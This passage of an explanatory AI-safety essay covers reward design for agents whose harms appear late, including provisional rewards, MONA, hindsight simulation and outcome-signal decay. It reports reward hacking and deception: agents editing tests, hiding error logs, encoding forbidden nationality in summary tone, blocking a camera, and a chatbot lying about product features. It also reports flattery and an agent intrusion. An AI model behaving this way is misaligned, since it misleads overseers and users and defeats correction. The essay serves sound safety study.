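One difference is the amount of data. Ktena and colleagues trained on 668 million examples, whereas the overseer in the invented example has 150 harms by version B. Another is the length of a run. The policies in Kubota and colleagues' tests make a single choice among ten actions, but an agent may take 100 steps. The ratio *w* for a whole run is the product of the ratios for each step. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each step, *w* is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, so a few runs could determine the whole estimate.

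The third difference is that an advertising model only predicts what users will do, while a reward changes what the agent does. If the developer underestimates how long one kind of harm takes to appear, training moves the agent towards actions that cause that harm. Suppose the developer has too little data to estimate separate delays for X and Y, so uses X's average of 10 days for both. Y's 2.8% visible harm at day 30 then looks like nearly all the harm it will ever do.

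| How the developer sets the reward | Average for X | Average for Y | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No harm yet" at 30 days | 0.952 | 0.972 | Y |
| Provisional reward, 10-day delay assumed for both | 0.950 | 0.970 | Y |
| Provisional reward, correct delay for each | 0.950 | 0.900 | X |
| "No harm yet" at 270 days | 0.950 | 0.905 | X |

A provisional reward that uses one delay for all actions is therefore hardly better than the 30-day review. Before real training, a developer could test for this problem in simulated tasks with both fast and slow harms. The developer would train one agent under each reward rule and compare how much harm each agent eventually does.

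### When employers should defer pay

Economists have studied a similar problem with people whose mistakes take time to appear. In *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard* (2012), Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi model a mortgage underwriter who can screen borrowers carefully or save the effort. The investors who buy the loans can't see which the underwriter did. Under the best contract, they pay the underwriter once, after a waiting period, if the loans have performed well enough by then. The wait can be short even if the mortgages last for decades, and bundling many loans together helps because investors can then detect careless screening sooner.

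Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, in *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), study how long the wait should be. Waiting gives the employer more information about how the employee behaved, but the employee values later pay less, so the employer has to offer more of it. In a simple case, the employer pays a bonus *B* on day *t* if no harm has appeared. Let *S*₁(*t*) be the chance of no harm by then if the employee is careful, *S*₀(*t*) the chance if not, *c* the cost of taking care, and *δ* the daily rate at which the employee discounts later pay, beyond the employer's own rate. The employee takes care if

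*B* × exp(−*δt*) × (*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)) ≥ *c*.

The smallest bonus that achieves this costs the employer *c* × exp(*δt*)/*J*(*t*) on average, where *J*(*t*) = 1 − *S*₀(*t*)/*S*₁(*t*) measures how well a clean record separates careful from careless work. Waiting longer lowers this cost as long as *J* grows by a larger percentage each day than *δ*. Suppose careful work never does harm, and careless work does harm 10% of the time, with the harm arriving after 90 days on average. The best wait is then about 330 days if *δ* is 0.03% a day (about 11% a year), and 67 days if *δ* is 1% a day.

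A reward becomes less useful to the developer as an AI agent changes, even though the agent doesn't need money sooner. A developer whose agent changes quickly should therefore accept less complete information when setting rewards, much as an employer with impatient staff should. The comparison is rough and leaves out the problem of slow harm. The underwriter in Hartman-Glaser et al.'s model chooses how carefully to screen loans, but not how soon bad loans will default. An employee who could choose between X and Y would earn a 30-day bonus more often with Y.

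A bonus can also influence an employee before it is paid, because expecting it gives them a reason to be careful. A training update changes the agent only when the developer applies it, so if the developer withholds the whole reward for a year, the agent learns nothing from the action until then. A model that knew its rewards could be revised might act on that expectation, as Cotra suggests, but a developer shouldn't rely on this without testing it.

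A developer can give a provisional reward for an AI's action early, with the expected later harm already subtracted, and keep correcting it for as long as the action can still do harm. This is possible because the developer can follow a positive reward with a negative one at any time. Employers defer bonuses partly because they can seldom take back money an employee has already spent.

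## Rewarding the plan or a simulated outcome

A developer can correct a provisional reward for hidden harm only if they eventually observe that harm. They can instead reward an action for how good it looks to a reviewer before any consequences occur, or show the reviewer a simulation of what would follow. Both methods use a prediction instead of waiting for the outcome, and they fail when the prediction is wrong in a way that training can exploit.

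### Judging results or judging plans

*Outcome-based supervision* rewards an agent for what its actions achieved, while *process-based supervision* rewards it for the steps it took, as judged by a reviewer. For a coding agent, outcome-based supervision might mean running the code and counting errors and complaints, and process-based supervision might mean reading the code and the agent's explanation of it.

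The main argument for rewarding results is that they expose faults reviewers miss. Anthropic's faulty change to Claude Code passed several human and automated reviews, so a reward based on those reviews would have encouraged it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, argued in 2022 that running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to evaluate it. He thought running the code mattered more as engineers improved and reviewers became less able to judge their decisions.

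But an agent rewarded for results can earn the reward by making them look good, for example by deleting the error log or talking users out of complaining. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites studies in which coding agents exploited or modified the tests that determined their reward. Rewards based on judged quality are open to manipulation too. The paper also cites evidence that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to approve its wrong answers.

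*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the developer wouldn't want. Developers usually deal with it by looking for cases and removing the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from Xiaomi, describes a grader that sets the reward of every confirmed case to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of runs throughout training, but that figure excludes any cases the grader missed.

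### How late corrections can lengthen an agent's aims

Christiano also described how correcting short-term tampering could produce an agent with long-term aims. Suppose an agent's reward depends on measurements from the first hour after it releases software, and it learns to hide trouble for that hour. The company finds out weeks later, labels those cases as bad and trains the agent on them. The agent may learn to leave the measurements alone, or it may learn to tamper only in ways the company won't discover later, which requires it to care about events far beyond its original task.

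He illustrated this with a population in which 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. Suppose only the short-term systems tamper in ways the company eventually discovers, and each round of correction removes 90% of them. The long-term systems then make up 34% of the population after one round and 84% after two, although no system has changed its goals.

One objection was that tampering would cost companies money, so they would insist on a proper fix. Christiano agreed that it would probably cost them something, but thought they could often train away a visible problem without fixing its cause. He put the chance of tampering becoming a significant problem under current methods at 40%, which he called a wild guess. The argument has no experimental support, but it applies directly to provisional rewards, because the longer a developer keeps correcting a reward, the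 longer an agent could benefit from hiding harm.

### How MONA limits planning

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that leaves later rewards out of training altogether. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which means that training looks only one step ahead while the overseer looks further. At each step, training favours the action with the highest total of:

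- *ordinary reinforcement learning:* the reward for this step + the expected rewards for all later steps
- *MONA:* the reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without observing what it leads to. The agent can still follow a long plan if the overseer can see why each step helps. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that would earn reward later, because later rewards don't count toward the current step.

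Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A reviewer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so both easy and thorough tests get a reward of 0.9. The agent's program would pass all the easy tests, for a reward of 1, but only 60% of the thorough ones, for a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA rewards the test-writing step only with the reviewer's score, which is 0.9 either way, so training gives the agent no reason to write easy tests.

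Farquhar and colleagues tested this and two other cases. Both methods used the same rewards, and only the treatment of later rewards differed.

| Task | Possible reward hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Make the tests too easy | High score on its own tests, poor code on hidden ones | Lower score on its own tests, better code on hidden ones |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Nearly perfect score | About 70% correct, the most possible without using nationality |
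| Push one box into a hole on a small grid | Block a camera and push in a second box | Hacked in 91.5% of episodes | Hacked in none |

In the loan task, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the agent's summary. The ordinarily trained agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers switched the nationalities, this agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

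The researchers later found that they had accidentally run a version that rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent hid its reasoning there too. This suggests that the monitor had not taught the agent to hide it. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality at all. Removing the penalty would therefore not have solved the problem.

The percentages for the camera task come from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which used results that the MONA team had released. Only two of the team's three ordinary runs with a neural network learned to block the camera, so 91.5% seems to describe a single run rather than the average.

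Those MONA runs used ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a developer would have. In the best run, the agent showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

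### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise it. In the loan task the lower reward was desirable, since the extra accuracy came from information the agent was not supposed to use. In other cases the agent would miss good strategies that people don't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

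The MONA paper proves that its method performs at least as well as copying an expert if the approval accurately measures how well the expert would do after each possible step. The proof assumes perfect training and defines performance as the measured reward, so it doesn't guarantee safety when that measure is wrong.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate reliably. In a summary of the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that a harmful plan might happen to look best to people at every step, or an agent might pursue one for reasons its training did not reward.

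MONA's creators advised against using it for existing systems in 2025, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and fix it before it did catastrophic harm. That advice may need revisiting, because agents are now more capable and OpenAI took almost two months to detect its model's intrusion into the Medicare portal.

### Harms the overseer does not foresee

MONA's most serious limitation for late harm is that it rewards what the overseer expects. In the earlier example, action X does harm 5% of the time, and action Y does harm 10% of the time but more slowly. If a reviewer expects both to do harm 5% of the time and finds Y slightly neater, MONA trains the agent to choose Y, just as the 30-day review did. Under outcome-based training, the developer could discover the mistake by waiting 270 days, but waiting doesn't help under MONA because the outcomes never enter the reward.

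The overseer could get help with the prediction, but some kinds of help bring back the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of deciding whether to approve a step by how much they depend on what the agent achieves. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. Asking forecasters to predict the result is riskier, because they might foresee that a trick will earn a high reward and report only that the step will succeed. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still, and using the real outcome is the same as ordinary training.

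They tested one of the riskier options in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the approval the agent received depended on whether that decision was correct. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the fixed copy responded to it. The simulated decision gave the overseer a better prediction of the outcome, but the training no longer protected against reward hacking.

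### Ratings given too early

Approval is also unreliable when the people giving it don't yet know how things turned out. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with some users, although a few expert testers felt the model behaved slightly oddly. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

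*When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied evaluators who see only part of what happened, and showed theoretically that training on their feedback can reward an AI for deceiving them. For example, an agent that installs a program and suppresses the error messages may get a better rating than one that leaves them visible. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this problem from its own, in which evaluators have to predict consequences that haven't happened yet and the AI can influence the prediction.

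### Showing evaluators simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a plausible outcome before they give a rating. In their main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot knows each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. After the customer decides, a simulation shows whether the chosen product meets the customer's requirement.

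In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose B. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

The researchers scored each choice by its real benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

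A larger language model acted as customer, evaluator and simulator during training. The researchers checked its judgments against people's by asking 30 participants to compare two chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten.

They then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots, half for each version. Participants rated the chatbot right after the conversation. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and the buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

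| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a developer who saw only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. Among people using the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction right after the conversation had no clear relationship with the benefit they got, so it fails as a surrogate for long-term satisfaction.

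This is good evidence that knowing the outcome changes people's ratings, and that training on better-informed ratings can make a chatbot more honest. It is much weaker evidence about late harm, because nobody owned or used a product, the outcome was a simulated fact about one feature, and the median participant finished the whole study in 4 minutes 54 seconds. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, and its reported significance levels match a calculation that treats all participants as independent. That probably overstates the precision, although the hindsight version did better consistently across scenarios.

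Feedback given in hindsight can also miss facts that the customer never learns. In another example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them. The customer bought it, and would have been satisfied on learning that it had the racks. The problem Lang and colleagues describe therefore remains even after the outcome is known, unless the evaluator also sees the alternatives.

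### Does an inaccurate simulator still help?

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. The chatbot therefore can't improve its rating by influencing the simulation. In their setting, a weaker simulator still helped. When they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, the average benefit to simulated customers was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

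Whether this holds elsewhere depends on the kind of error. Random errors slow learning, but errors that favour one kind of action can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose a simulator of X and Y gets one outcome in five wrong at random. The average reward is then 0.77 for X and 0.74 for Y instead of 0.95 and 0.90, so training still favours X. But if the simulator models the first 30 days perfectly and then stops, training favours Y, as it did with the 30-day review.

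An agent can benefit from such an error without influencing the simulator. If it takes actions whose harm the simulator misses, training will strengthen those actions. The chatbot case is also unusually favourable because a product's features are separate from what the chatbot says about them, so the developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. That isn't possible when the simulator predicts the effects of an agent's code, because it needs the code as input.

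Even an accurate simulation has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after *N* steps, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − *γ*),

where *γ* is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If each step is a day, daily rewards run from 0 to 1 and *γ* is 0.99, the largest possible error after 90 days is 40 on a scale of 100. After a year it is 2.5. The formula gives a worst case, but it shows that a short simulation guarantees little about harm that comes late.

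Developers already train agents with simulators of software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that predicts what a terminal, a search engine or another tool would return after each of an agent's actions. In simulated searches, the model has access to the answer the agent is looking for and must not reveal it by accident. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, concludes that their usefulness depends on how closely they match the real environment. Predicting the result of the next command is much easier than predicting an outage three months later, so good results on the first task don't show that a simulator can do the second.

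### How outcome signals fade over many steps

Rewarding real outcomes is also difficult when a run has many steps, because the final result may contain little information about an early step. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that this information can shrink exponentially with the number of steps between the two. This happens because the result also depends on later mistakes and corrections, so a run can fail after a sound early decision or succeed after a poor one.

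Let *Δ*² measure how strongly a good and a bad version of a step differ at first, and let *η* be the share of that difference that survives each later step. After *H* steps the remaining signal is *Δ*² × *η*^*H*. With *n* recorded outcomes, a developer can detect it only up to about

*H* = ln(*n* × *Δ*²)/ln(1/*η*).

With 10,000 outcomes, a *Δ*² of 0.2 and an *η* of 0.85, Emadi's limit is 47 steps. If *η* is 0.90, it rises to 72. At an *η* of 0.85, collecting ten times as many outcomes extends the limit by only 14 steps, and evaluating a step 100 steps before the end would take about 57 million outcomes. Running the agent several times from the same point helps even less if the runs tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, any number of repeated runs provides no more information than ten independent ones.

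When a run exceeds the limit, someone has to judge intermediate steps. If the signal fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checkpoints are best. With 1,000 outcomes, the same *Δ*² and an *η* of 0.85, the limit is about 33 steps, so a run of 100 steps needs three checkpoints, one every 25 steps. If the signal fades faster in some parts of the run, checkpoints should be closer together there.

Adding up the scores for each step can still reward the wrong thing. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right will average 99 correct steps in a 100-step task, but it will get all 100 right only 37% of the time. If one wrong step can ruin the result, the reward has to reflect whether the whole sequence is sound.

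Emadi's conclusion seems to conflict with a 2025 result by Jia and colleagues, who found that learning from outcomes needs at most moderately more data than learning from step-by-step judgements. Their result assumes that the recorded runs adequately cover the situations a new policy would reach. Emadi argues that this assumption fails in long processes where every step can go wrong, because the data needed for such coverage grows exponentially. The disagreement is therefore about whether the assumption holds for a given agent. Emadi's tests used artificial processes and grade-school mathematics problems, so they don't show what the limit would be for a coding agent.

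The limit also applies only when the developer has nothing but the final outcome. Tracing an outage to a particular line of code, for example, provides information that a record of success or failure leaves out. The limit depends on the number of steps rather than the time elapsed. A single payment may be easy to evaluate once its harm appears, even if that takes five months, while the first of 200 steps completed in an hour may not be.

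### Choosing a method and combining them

| Basis for the reward | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes, corrected for delay | Harm appears soon, runs are short, and the agent can't alter the measurements | The agent learns to hide harm or delay it |
| The overseer's approval of each step | Reviewers understand the work, but the measurements are unreliable or the agent could tamper with them | Nobody foresees the harm |
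| A simulated outcome | People judge well once they know the facts, and a simulator can supply those facts independently of the agent | The simulator consistently misses one kind of harm |

A developer can reward each step for its quality as judged by reviewers, and use the late outcomes only to test the reviewers. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 actions and expect 50 to do harm, but after five months 100 have done so. The developer investigates why and teaches the reviewers to recognise the fault. The reviewers then judge later actions better, but only for faults that a person now understands.

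This lets some information about outcomes back into training, so it weakens MONA's protection. If the developer repeats the process many times, agents whose harm escapes investigation will have an advantage, which is a slower form of Christiano's problem. Random audits reduce that advantage if they use records the agent can't change. The developer should also test whether the agent tampers when it has an opportunity to do so that never came up in training.

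Simulation is best used before approval, to find problems that the reviewer can then check. If a simulation shows that a change would delete customer records, the reviewer can confirm this in the code and reject the change. If the simulation shows no problem, the reviewer should not give higher approval for that reason alone, because an agent rewarded for clean simulations would learn to produce actions whose harm the simulator misses.
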